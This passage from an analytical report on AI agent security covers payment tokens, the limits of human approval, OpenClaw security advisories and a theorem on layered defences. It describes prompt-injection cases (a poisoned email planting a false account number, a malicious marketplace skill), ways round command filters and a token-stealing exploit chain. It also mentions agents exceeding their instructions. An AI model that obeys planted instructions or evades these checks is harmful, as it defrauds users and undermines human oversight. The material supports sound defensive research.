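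### Two tokens for one payment

A narrow token shows how much these principles could change a single payment. At ten on Monday morning, the office manager agrees to pay the caterer's invoice for 420 euros. With a broad permanent token, the assistant can pay any amount to anyone, today or next year. With a narrow one, the payment service accepts a request only if it meets three conditions:

account = caterer's account ∧ amount ≤ 420 euros ∧ 10:00 ≤ time < 11:00

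The payment service has to enforce the limits. If they existed only in the assistant's instructions, a malicious email could lead the assistant to exceed them, and a thief with the token could ignore them.

| What goes wrong | Broad permanent token | Narrow token |
|---|---|---|
| An email changes the account number after the service issues the token | The stranger gets the money | The service refuses the payment |
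| A thief copies the token | The thief can pay anyone until the firm cancels it | The thief can pay only the caterer, and only until 11:00 |
| The assistant repeats the request by mistake | The caterer may get paid twice | The caterer may still get paid twice within the hour |
| The account number was already false when the service issued the token | The stranger gets the money | The stranger gets up to 420 euros per payment within the hour |

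The fixed payee is the main protection against theft, because a thief with the narrow token could not send the money to a different account, even within the hour. The amount and the time limit matter more when the payee is dishonest or the account number is wrong.

Preventing repeated payments requires a further rule. Biometric Update's article on agent authority describes a design for access requests in which the receiving system accepts each permission once. If the reply gets lost and the same caller resends the identical request, the system only returns the original tracking number. For the caterer's invoice, this would allow a single payment of up to 420 euros, however often the assistant tried.

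This arrangement requires the payment service to support such detailed limits and the firm to obtain a new token for every invoice. If the assistant's program could request a token for any payee without further checks, an attacker who controlled the program could request one for a stranger's account, and the firm would face the risks of a broad token despite the extra work. It would be safer for the payment service to issue each token only after the owner had confirmed the payment on a page that the assistant couldn't operate.

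The false account number from the March email could still defeat this. If the assistant filled in the confirmation page from its saved note and the owner confirmed it, the service would issue a token for one payment of the right amount to the stranger.

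## Human approval

The protection the owner provides by checking the assistant's work depends on when she checks it, what the screen shows her and how many requests she has already answered that day.

### Before, during and after an action

A person can approve an action before it happens, interrupt the agent while it works, or review its logs afterwards. All three can count as a "human in the loop", but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that people in these different roles see different information.

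| Form of oversight | What the owner sees | What she takes on trust | What she can prevent or undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | One proposed action, such as a payment with its payee, account number and amount | The screen matches what the program will send, and the details are right | The whole action, because it hasn't happened yet |
| Interruption | The agent's steps as it takes them | The display includes every step that matters | Only the steps still to come |
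| Log review | A record of requests, tool calls and results | The record is complete and unaltered | Only what someone can reverse, such as a deleted calendar entry |

Requiring approval before an action can prevent all the harm it would cause, but each answer covers only one request. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, watched the agent try another approach, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the intended limit. An agent can also ask too late, after it has done something irreversible and the person can no longer prevent it.

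Interrupting an agent limits the damage but doesn't undo what it has already done. If the assistant is emailing 40 guests the wrong address and the owner stops it after 12, she still has to send 12 corrections. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that stopping an agent also withdraw any open approval requests, so that a late click can't trigger an action the owner meant to prevent.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code interrupted it in 5 percent of turns and experienced users in about 9 percent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of sessions with full automatic approval rose from about 20 percent to over 40 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. But the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or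 corrections, so the figures are only weak evidence that users would spot an attack.

Logs come too late to stop a payment, but they can help prevent the next one. According to OpenAI (2026), ordinary security logs record that a program started or a file changed, and investigators have to work out why. Logs from its Codex agent can add the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked network connections. To explain the caterer fraud, an investigator would need the records from both March and May. AWS and the SANS Institute recommend keeping every prompt, tool call and response in storage that nobody can alter, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. Even a perfect log of the owner's approval can't show whether she understood the request when she clicked.

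Long records are also hard to check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a better display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

### Is the approver a separate layer?

The main argument for counting the owner as a layer is that she decides outside the model. An email that causes the model to request a payment won't necessarily persuade her. She may have information the assistant lacks, for example that the caterer said nothing about changing banks when they spoke last week, and she can phone the caterer to check.

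The argument depends on the program around the model enforcing the pause. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) found that some approval checkpoints exist only as instructions to the model. If the office assistant asked the owner for approval only because its system prompt told it to, an email that got the model to skip that step would let it act without her approval.

The main objection to human approval is that the approver usually judges a description supplied by the system under attack. An attacker who can influence the agent may also be able to influence what the approval screen displays. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* notes that the model writes the description, so a dangerous command can come with a calm explanation. It recommends that the screen start with the surrounding program's own reason for asking.

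Many approval screens give the person little information for judging a request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial agents show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

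Anthropic designed its automatic approver so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the approver is a model that sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool outputs. A human approver often sees the agent's explanation along with the command.

The office assistant's approval screen shows the payee, account number and amount, which the program takes directly from the payment request so that the model can't misdescribe them. However, a false account number looks like any other. The screen would be more useful if it also showed that the number came from an email in March and didn't match the firm's contact list. The owner's approval is a separate layer of security only to the extent that she has evidence the attacker didn't supply.

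### What approval rates measure

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests, up from the 93 percent the company reported in March. Anthropic suggests that many people click through without reading, but adds that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval.

Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. For example, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic reviewer at OpenAI that approved 713 of 720 requests, or 99 percent. The rejected plans are also ambiguous, since a developer may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach.

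Plan-based supervision seems to make agents less likely to take problematic actions. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four forms of supervision with 48 people. Agents took fewer such actions under the plan-based forms, but people did not become correspondingly better at stopping them once they were visible. Someone approving a plan to "pay the caterer" would also not see the account number.

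### Do people notice a harmful action?

Testing whether people catch harmful actions requires an action known to be harmful. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode, in which a model rather than the user checks actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

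The company was testing its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects, and someone with their own money or files at risk might read more carefully. But the gap is very large, and the testers knew they were being evaluated.

The results also suggest that a human adds little to an automatic check. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those, or about 5 percent. Using both would have raised the detection rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. A person who saw only the few requests that an automatic check flagged as doubtful might do better, but the study didn't test this.

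Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, studied people using agents that an attacker had compromised. Each of 303 participants completed three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, and the researchers then asked them about anything unusual. With a static warning at the start, participants noticed something wrong 8.6 percent of the time. A constant reminder raised this to 20 percent, and an alert that interrupted suspicious output raised it to 25 percent. Technical professionals did no better than other users.

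These figures measure how many people were suspicious, including those who answered "unsure", not how many attacks were prevented. The comparison between warnings is also less certain than it looks, because Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people, but their results tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60.

The alert helped more when people could easily check the output. It raised detection from 9.8 to 50 percent in a web search task, but only from 9.3 to 15 percent in the email task. The office manager's situation is closer to the email task, because an alert about an account number helps little unless she has a trusted number to compare it with.

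Smaller studies also found that people miss problems that nothing draws attention to. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily identified mistakes that caused a visible failure but often missed those that passed the automatic tests, while remaining confident in their checking. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), only two participants in 14 coding sessions caught security problems that nobody had pointed out.

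*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested 22 people on websites designed to manipulate visitors. In 14 of 16 tasks, people fell for fewer of the manipulative designs when supervising an agent than when working alone, although supervision narrowed their attention and added to their mental workload. Each person supervised only eight tasks, far fewer than the requests a coding agent can generate in a day.

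### More requests, less attention

Anthropic's testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's detection rate stayed level.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar decline over months of real work. The study analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code changes proposed by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Written comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent between the earliest and latest tenths of the reviews. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient towards all code.

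Yu and colleagues consider habit the most likely explanation for the fall in comments, but acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved, which would also reduce comments. Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence of fatigue because every planted command was dangerous.

Frequent requests also lead people to switch approval off. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had approved actions automatically in 80 of these, and the approval prompt was uninformative in 31, with some reports involving both. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and argues that too many requests can make an agent less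 safe.

### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose the office assistant makes 100 requests a day and one request in 10,000 is harmful. The owner would see a harmful request about once every 100 days. If she catches a share *c* of them, the average time between harmful requests that get through is:

days = 1 / (requests per day × harmful share × (1 − *c*))

If the reviewer catches 60 percent of harmful requests, one gets through about every 250 days, since 1 / (100 × 0.0001 × 0.4) = 250. She would answer about 16,700 requests for each harmful one she caught. At the 13.6 percent detection rate of Anthropic's testers, one would get through about every 116 days. At the 5 percent rate seen after 50 requests, one would get through about every 105 days, compared with every 100 days with no reviewer.

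Now suppose only payments need approval. Two of the 100 daily requests are payments, and half of all harmful requests are payments. Harmful payments and other harmful requests would then each occur about once every 200 days. The table shows how often each kind would get through.

| Arrangement | Approvals per day | Harmful payments | Other harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner approves everything and catches 60% | 100 | Every 500 days | Every 500 days |
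| Owner approves only payments and still catches 60% | 2 | Every 500 days | Every 200 days |
| Owner approves only payments and catches 90% | 2 | Every 2,000 days | Every 200 days |
| The same, with an automatic check that catches 89% of other harmful actions | 2 | Every 2,000 days | About every 1,800 days |

Limiting approval to payments saves the owner 98 interruptions a day, but doesn't by itself make the firm safer. Safety improves when the owner checks each payment more carefully and something else checks the other actions. The 90 percent figure is an assumption, and no study cited here measured how much detection improves when a person reviews two requests a day instead of 100.

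The calculation also treats every harmful request as equally easy to catch. If nothing on the screen distinguishes the stranger's account number from the caterer's, the owner will almost never catch that fraud, even with one request a day. An attacker can also try again. If she catches 60 percent of harmful requests, at least one of three independent attempts would get through 78 percent of the time, unless catching the first put her on guard.

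### Saving approval for costly actions

Under the AWS and SANS guidance, a person would approve high-impact actions however confident the system is, and low-impact actions would run unattended when confidence is high. The office assistant would need approval for payments and emails to outsiders, but not for calendar searches. High-impact actions may be rare. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of nearly a million sampled tool calls were irreversible, although Claude classified the calls and almost half were for software engineering. An assistant that pays bills and sends email would probably make a higher share of irreversible calls.

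A developer can also make more actions reversible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, trial runs and recycle bins. The assistant could save its email to the 40 guests as a draft, so that the owner checks one message before any guest receives it.

Automatic checks can then handle much of the rest. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because reading changes nothing and developers can reverse the edits. A model checks most other actions. In tests that Anthropic reported in March, it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

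In an OpenAI sample of 10,000 agent actions, automatic review reduced the number of user interruptions from 720 to three. Of those actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer handled the other 720, approving 713 and refusing seven. After the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. The sample doesn't show how many of the approved actions were harmful. In separate tests with artificial cases, the reviewer caught 90.3 percent of actions in which the agent overstepped its instructions and 99.3 percent of selected prompt injection attacks. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer can be misled and cannot catch harm done inside the sandbox.

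Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though its testers did poorly in its experiment. This is reasonable if requests to approve such changes are rare and the reviewer has time to investigate, conditions that the experiment did not reproduce.

Requiring approval only for actions that are hard to undo can miss harmful actions that are easy to undo. When the assistant saved the false account number in March, the owner could have deleted the note at any time before May, so this rule would have allowed the assistant to save it without approval.

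## Where flaws have been found in practice

The owner's approval also depends on the software that requests it. If a flaw let a stranger pose as her, the stranger could approve a payment without deceiving her.

Suwansathit and colleagues classified the 470 security advisories that researchers filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026 against OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. An advisory is a published notice of a specific security flaw in a piece of software, and doesn't mean that anyone has exploited the flaw. A coordinated audit produced 73 advisories by 16 February, another 150 followed by the end of that month, and 247 more came by mid-April. The total is large partly because so many people were looking for flaws. OpenClaw became popular before it had a mature process for handling reports. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026)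 reports that it had more than 330,000 stars on GitHub.

### The ten surfaces

A request to OpenClaw passes through several programs. An adapter for each chat service, such as Telegram or Slack, receives the message and checks whether the sender is on a list of permitted people. It then passes the message to the gateway, the central program that connects the other parts and checks their credentials. Another program assembles the context window and calls the model. If the model requests a command, the gateway passes the request to a program on the user's computer, which checks it against a list of permitted commands. The command then runs directly on the computer or inside a container that serves as a sandbox.

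Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the advisories by where in this system each flaw lay. They also give the counts from an earlier snapshot, taken in February.

| Surface | February | April |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 40 (21.1%) | 121 (25.7%) |
| Chat channels | 35 (18.4%) | 119 (25.3%) |
| Command filter | 46 (24.2%) | 77 (16.4%) |
| Tool dispatch (carrying out the model's tool requests) | 40 (21.1%) | 69 (14.7%) |
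| Container boundary | 17 (8.9%) | 39 (8.3%) |
| Plugins and skills | 7 (3.7%) | 28 (6.0%) |
| Context window | 5 (2.6%) | 11 (2.3%) |
| Host operating system | 0 | 3 (0.6%) |
| Connection to the model provider | 0 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Messages between agents | 0 | 1 (0.2%) |
| Total | 190 | 470 |

The command filter fell from first place to third even though its count rose by 31. Of the 280 advisories added after the snapshot, 165 concerned the gateway or the chat channels. Those parts may have had more flaws left to find, or reviewers may have turned their attention to them.

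The gateway also has more serious flaws than any other part, with seven rated critical and 47 rated high, or 45 percent of its advisories. The container boundary has far fewer advisories but almost the same proportion of serious ones, with two critical and 14 high out of 39.

The paper's detailed analysis of individual surfaces still uses the February counts of 35 advisories for chat channels, 40 for the gateway and seven for plugins and skills. Its figure of 57 for tool dispatch adds the February counts for tools and containers. The 35 channel advisories are less than a third of the April total for channels.

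### A display name as proof of identity

Thirteen of the 35 channel advisories in the February snapshot report that OpenClaw's adapters accepted a user's chosen name as proof of who was writing. Chat services usually let users choose this name, but also give each account a permanent identifier.

On Nextcloud Talk, for example, any user can change their display name. Suppose the office firm ran its assistant on OpenClaw and allowed only the owner to give it orders by chat. A colleague could pass the check by changing their display name to match the owner's entry on the list of allowed users. The model would then receive the colleague's request as if it came from the owner, so training it against prompt injection would not help.

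Telegram usernames carry a further risk because a user can give one up and someone else can claim it. A firm that listed a trusted contact by username might later give a stranger access. OpenClaw's developers had written a test to confirm that a listed username let its holder in. When they fixed the flaw, they kept the test and reversed the expected result. They also supplied a tool that replaces listed usernames with permanent numeric IDs, since the fix would otherwise have locked out legitimate users.

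The other 22 channel advisories in the snapshot have different causes. In ten, OpenClaw accepted incoming messages without properly verifying that they came from the chat service. In the remaining 12, an adapter either leaked information such as credentials or passed unsafe content to the agent.

Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the repeated identity mistake to developers building each adapter separately, and argue that one shared identity check would have prevented all 13 flaws. If the developers had made the same mistake in a shared check, it might have produced a single advisory, so the channel count partly reflects how many chat services OpenClaw supports.

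### A filter that judged commands by their text

OpenClaw's command filter decides from the text of a command whether to allow it. The shell, the program that carries out typed commands, may interpret the same text differently. Developers fixed three flaws of this kind between 22 and 24 February:

- A command can continue on a second line, which the shell joins to the first. The filter misread the line break and could miss another command hidden there.
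- Some programs bundle many tools under one name. If the user permanently approved one tool in the bundle, the filter could save its approval for the whole bundle, including a tool that runs arbitrary commands.
- Many tools accept shortened names for their options. The filter blocked a dangerous option by its full name but let a shortened form through.

Adding more forbidden text to the filter would not fix the underlying problem. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend that the filter work out what the shell would do with a command and refuse anything it can't interpret. Alternatively, they suggest running approved programs directly, without a shell. This would remove the line-break flaw, much as sending commands and data separately prevents SQL injection. The other two flaws would remain, because bundled programs select their own tools and ordinary programs expand their own shortened options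 even without a shell.

The sandbox had a similar weakness. OpenClaw passed its settings to the container software without checking them, so anyone who could influence the settings could give the container access to the host computer. The fix added 691 lines of code and removed six, which suggests there had been little checking before.

### A skill that relied on its user

A skill called yahoofinance on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, was advertised as a source of financial data but had no financial features. Its instruction file listed an extra program as a requirement and included steps for the user to download and run it. OpenClaw loads such files into the context window as trusted instructions, so the agent could present these steps to its user as ordinary setup. Anyone who followed them ran the attacker's program.

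The command filter could not stop this because the user ran the program outside OpenClaw. A scan of the skill's files would not have found the malicious program either, because the attacker kept it on other sites. Suwansathit and colleagues describe the attack as taking place entirely within the model's context, but only the persuasion did. The harm happened on the user's computer and required the user's help.

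They recommend that the marketplace review skills before publication and sign them, and that OpenClaw label third-party instructions so the model can tell them from the owner's. Signing alone would have done little here, because the version published on ClawHub was itself malicious.

A count of advisories can miss cases like this one. Suwansathit and colleagues cite an ordinary GitHub report for it, not an advisory, so it may not be among the 28 advisories for plugins and skills. The malicious instructions were in the skill, and OpenClaw loaded them as designed.

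### From a tool call to control of the computer

Three gateway flaws could be combined to take over the computer on which OpenClaw ran. In outline:

1. The code that sends messages through the gateway accepted any address as the gateway's, including one chosen by an attacker.
2. A tool available to the agent accepted any address too. Because OpenClaw sends its access token when it connects, an attacker's server could collect the token.
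3. Anyone with the token could connect to the real gateway as an operator and change the list of approved commands. The attacker could then run a command of their choice with full access to the computer.

OpenClaw's developers fixed the first two flaws by restricting the addresses and the third by blocking remote changes to the approval list. Each fix looks like a routine correction in one part of the program.

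The number of advisories does not show how serious the flaws were in combination. The paper's summary refers to three advisories of moderate or high severity, but its references give only two advisory numbers, one of which covers the first two fixes. A table of flaws by surface would list two more entries for the gateway.

It would also hide the model's role. The attack starts with a tool call containing the attacker's address, and prompt injection is an obvious way to cause one. The advisories still belong under the gateway, because the developers could fix something there.

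### Why so few advisories concern the context window

Only 11 of the 470 advisories concern the context window. That count mainly reflects which problems lead to an advisory, so it doesn't show that prompt injection is rare.

Suwansathit and colleagues describe four context-window advisories in which OpenClaw gave outside text a trusted position. In one, it copied a Slack channel's description into the system prompt. The others involved log headers, link names and folder names. Developers can close each of these routes by changing where the program puts the text, but that won't close the route through the office assistant's mailbox, because the assistant has to read the caterer's email.

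OpenClaw's own rules reinforce this difference. In February 2026, its security policy listed prompt injection attacks as out of scope. The project's documentation says such reports are usually closed without action unless the attacker also gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox. Yet the security programme's page says "nothing is out of scope" and names both direct and indirect injection as risks. These statements are compatible if the project treats injection as a general danger to reduce and reserves advisories for specific bugs.

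To cope with the many findings from AI-driven scanners, the same programme gives low priority to reports that lack steps to reproduce the problem, evidence of its impact and advice on fixing it. This requirement also favours ordinary bugs, since nobody can submit a patch that stops a language model from being manipulated. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect injection isn't a technical problem that a company can solve and then stop working on.

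Prompt injection can also be one step in exploiting a flaw in another part of the system. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* describes a tool that lets the model change the gateway's settings. Developers kept a list of settings the model was not allowed to change, but they added new settings to the program faster than they updated the list. A model under an attacker's influence could therefore save dangerous changes, including some that affected which commands could run. The flaw is located in the gateway, but it matters largely because of prompt injection.

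Where a flaw is located can be a matter of judgement. Suwansathit and colleagues date one advisory to February. In that case, OpenClaw stored messages sent from one agent session to another as though the user had typed them, and the fix labels each message with its origin. Their February snapshot lists no advisories for messages between agents, so they either counted this one under another surface or took the snapshot before it appeared.

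### Flaws that need a model

Flaws can also be counted by whether an attack has to pass through a model. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) collected 2,888 published flaws in 230 open-source AI components taken from Huntr, a platform that pays people to report flaws in AI software. Five researchers then examined how an attacker would exploit each flaw.

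The researchers judged that 2,772 of the flaws had nothing to do with language models. Of the remaining 116, 75 were in LLM software but could be exploited without using a model. The Langflow flaw that let website visitors run their own code would belong in this group. Exploiting the other 41, only 1.4 percent of the original collection, required a model to do something. They published the 116 flaws as a dataset called LiLCVE.

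In 20 of the 41 cases, a program ran code or calculations that a model had written. Seven involved database queries written by a model, and another seven its choice of tools or the details it gave them. In the last seven, a program displayed or processed the model's output unsafely. All of these are faults in how a program handles what the model produces. LiLCVE would not record a case in which a malicious email led the office assistant to request an ordinary payment to the wrong account and every program worked as designed.

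The small share therefore measures only part of the danger of prompt injection. It may also be too low, because the researchers left cases out of the 41 when the evidence was insufficient.

Flaws that need a model do seem unusually serious. Ma and colleagues report that 51.2 percent of the 41 were critical. It is less clear how far this exceeds the share for other flaws, because the paper's figures differ. The abstract gives gaps of 15.5 percent over other flaws in LLM software and 30.3 percent over conventional flaws, while the main text gives 28.8 and 35.1 percent. The margin of error would be wide in any case, with a sample of 41 from components chosen by a bounty platform.

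These flaws also appear harder to repair automatically. Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of repair agent and model, and 16 of them fixed no flaws in at least one category. On average, 72.3 percent of the patches passed either the security tests or the functional tests, but not both. The models included GPT-5.2-Codex, and newer ones may do better.

### Injections on public web pages

Google searched public web pages for prompt injections to find out what attackers were trying, since lists of flaws show only what they could do. It used Common Crawl, an archive that adds a snapshot of two to three billion pages each month.

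Google first searched for phrases common in known injections, such as instructions addressed to any AI reading the page. Gemini then judged whether each suspicious passage belonged to the page's normal content, and people checked the results. These later checks were necessary because most initial matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection.

Many of the genuine injections were pranks, such as hidden text telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Some site owners wanted assistants to add useful context to a summary, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business. Some tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finished loading. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and several were meant to make an agent delete the files on its user's computer. Google found little sophistication in these malicious injections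 and considered the file-deletion attempt it examined unlikely to work.

The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published the increase without the underlying counts, so it could be a rise from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The growth may also reflect website owners' experiments more than organised crime. But Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites, which Forcepoint took as a sign of organised tools. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

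A search for familiar phrases will miss attacks that read like normal text, as the March email about the caterer's new bank account did. The archive also excludes private email and most social media. Google's results are good evidence that people have begun planting injections in public, but they don't measure how often agents follow those injections or how many better-hidden ones exist.

### What researchers study

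Academic papers and reports of flaws in OpenClaw have concentrated on different parts of the agent. Chu sorted 116 papers by the layer they address and by how long an attack takes to cause harm. Some papers fit more than one combination of layer and time, so there are 144 assignments. The table groups OpenClaw's surfaces with the closest of Chu's layers, but the match is approximate.

| Part of the agent | OpenClaw advisories | Chu's paper assignments |
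|---|---|---|
| Model and its reasoning | 13 (2.8%) | 54 (37.5%) |
| Memory | No separate surface | 25 (17.4%) |
| Tools, commands and the host computer | 188 (40.0%) | 27 (18.8%) |
| Messages between agents | 1 (0.2%) | 15 (10.4%) |
| Installed tools, skills and packages | 28 (6.0%) | 12 (8.3%) |
| Logs and accountability | No separate surface | 11 (7.6%) |
| Gateway and chat channels | 240 (51.1%) | No clear layer |

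Just over half of the advisories concern the gateway and chat channels, which have no obvious place in Chu's seven layers. Many of these flaws involve checking who is sending a message or what a token permits, and they are hard to place because Chu's model has no layer for credentials. Suwansathit and colleagues describe memory as one of OpenClaw's seven main components, but it is not one of their ten surfaces. They could therefore count a false note in memory only under another heading, such as the context window.

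Neither distribution can be called the better measure of risk, because a paper may describe a weakness shared by every agent, while an advisory may concern one line in one adapter. Researchers also tend to study what is new about agents rather than familiar flaws such as faulty login checks. Chu's search excluded most vendor advisories, conference talks and reports by professional testers, so it was unlikely to include flaws like OpenClaw's.

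### The gap in research on slow attacks

Only nine of Chu's 144 assignments, or 6.3 percent, deal with slow attacks on the upper three layers (coordination, ecosystem and governance). Chu considers this the central gap in the research. Slow attacks here take effect in a later session, develop by gradual drift or wait for a trigger.

Even a count of nine may overstate the work done. Four of the nine are on governance, and Chu notes that two of those four are really studies of model alignment that also count under the cognitive layer.

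But the figure doesn't show that researchers especially neglect this combination. The upper three layers received 38 assignments in all, and slow attacks received 39. If layer and timing were unrelated, the expected overlap would be:

38 × 39 / 144 ≈ 10.3

Nine is close to that. The data do show that upper layers and slow attacks each receive about a quarter of the attention. Chu also argues that the neglected area contains the most severe threats, but the coding covers only layer and timing, so the counts can't be used to test this.

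Chu alone assigned the papers, and nobody measured how often a second reader would have agreed. When Chu removed papers at random or changed some of the assignments, the share stayed between about 4.8 and 8.3 percent. Chu acknowledges that these checks address random errors but not a consistent bias. One rule placed doubtful papers in the lower layer and the faster time class, which could have made the gap look larger. Another rule worked in the opposite direction, allowing Chu to include 26 recent papers with few citations because they addressed neglected topics.

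Chu also claims that none of ten surveyed security benchmarks tests slow attacks, and that progress against these attacks therefore can't be measured. The survey itself contains a counterexample, BackdoorLLM, which isn't among the ten. It describes BackdoorLLM as a comprehensive benchmark for backdoors, which Chu classes as slow attacks because they wait for a trigger.

Later work has made the claim out of date for attacks through memory. Dash and colleagues' benchmark and Pulipaka and colleagues' experiments both follow attacks into later sessions, and both produced rates that a developer could use to compare defences. Chu's own proposed standard is stricter and requires at least five session changes between planting an attack and measuring its harm. A test that moves straight to the next session can't show, for instance, whether the false account number from the March email would survive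 two months of merging and summarising.

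## Whether securing each layer secures the whole agent

An agent may be insecure even if every layer has a defence that has been tested separately. An attack could get past a defence built for a different layer, or parts that passed their own tests could cause harm when they work together.

### A defence that reads only its own layer

Chu argues that a defence at one layer has no power to detect an attack at another, and states this as a theorem with three premises:

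1. The layers' representations, the forms *Rᵢ* in which attacks on each layer appear, don't overlap.
2. The defence is "pure", meaning that its alerts depend only on what it reads from its own layer. For example, a program that checks the format of the payment tool's records never looks at stored notes.
3. The attack is "localized", meaning that its harmful content appears only in its own layer and the contents of every other layer stay statistically the same.

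The conclusion follows at once. If an attack on memory leaves the payment tool's records unchanged, the format checker receives the same kind of input with or without the attack, so:

P(alert | attack) = P(alert | no attack)

The checker may still raise an alert by coincidence. If it wrongly flags 2 percent of normal records, it will also raise an alert during 2 percent of attacks on memory.

Chu concludes that every undefended layer is exploitable in the worst case, because a rational attacker will choose whichever layer has no defence. Adding defences at other layers doesn't help. For example, a combination of defences that never reads memory does nothing against an attack confined to memory.

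### How much the definitions do

The conclusion follows mostly from the definitions. A localized attack changes nothing outside its own layer, and a pure defence reads nothing outside its own layer, so a pure defence in one layer can't detect a localized attack in another. That is true, but it doesn't show how common localized attacks are.

Chu states the third premise differently in two places. In the main text, the premise requires only that the attacker put the harmful content in one layer. Because the layers' representations don't overlap, Chu infers that the other layers won't change. But the agent's later actions can change them. Once the program loads a false account number from memory, the model may put that number in a payment request, which belongs to the tool layer.

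The appendix closes this gap by requiring a localized attack, by definition, to leave every other layer unchanged. The theorem is then sound, but it applies to far fewer attacks. An attack on memory that never changed a tool call could not move the firm's money. The theorem covers the caterer fraud at most until the false note in memory affects a payment.

The main text also claims that the defence can't block the attack, but the appendix refers only to alerts. A defence can block an attack without detecting it. If the payment program sends money only to account numbers in the firm's contact list, it will reject the number in the false note without reading the note.

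The theorem doesn't cover most of Chu's own examples of dangerous attacks, because they cross layers. One starts in a tool output, enters memory and ends in an action that nobody can trace to its cause. Another starts in an installed component, puts a backdoor in the model's weights and later changes the agent's reasoning. Chu points out that no single-layer defence observes the whole chain. But a defence that blocks one step can stop the attack without observing the others.

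As empirical support, Chu cites the survey's grid of seven layers and four time classes, in which seven of the 28 combinations have no published defence. Three of those seven have documented attacks. These gaps are worth filling, but they don't show that defences built for other layers fail there. The theorem also doesn't distinguish between fast and slow attacks.

### Text from every layer in one window

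The premise that representations never overlap is hardest to justify in the context window. Xu and Chen describe how an agent combines its instructions with retrieved documents and tool outputs in that window, along with stored text when it reuses its memory. A program that checks the assembled window therefore reads material from several layers at once, so it isn't a pure defence and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

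Chu anticipates this objection. Defences that read several layers can do better than the theorem's limit, but Chu insists on analysing them as combinations of layer-specific parts and keeping the controls at each layer. Chu also considers their exclusion from the theorem unimportant in practice, because most deployed defences read only one representation.

Chu's own evidence casts doubt on that last claim. Chu says that filtering user input and tool outputs is the most widely deployed kind of defence, and lists it under both the foundation and tool layers. Both jobs involve reading text, so one program could do both. The action log Chu proposes for the governance layer also draws on other layers, because it includes a digital fingerprint of each memory entry the agent read and each tool output it used. Investigators could match those fingerprints with earlier writes to memory.

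The instruction to analyse combinations is sound, provided the analysis includes comparisons between the parts. Suppose a dishonest florist, who also supplies the firm, gets the office assistant to save the florist's account number as the caterer's. The owner often asks to pay the caterer, and the firm often pays the florist, so separate checks on her request and on the account number in the payment request would find nothing unusual. A program that compared the two would find that the account belongs to the wrong supplier.

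### A text filter on retrieved memories

Chu illustrates the separation between layers with a perplexity filter, which flags improbable wording. The filter works on text, so it can't inspect embeddings, the lists of numbers a program uses to search memory. But the firm could place the filter between the memory search and the context window, where it would check every retrieved note before the model processed it. Three attacks show how separate the layers are.

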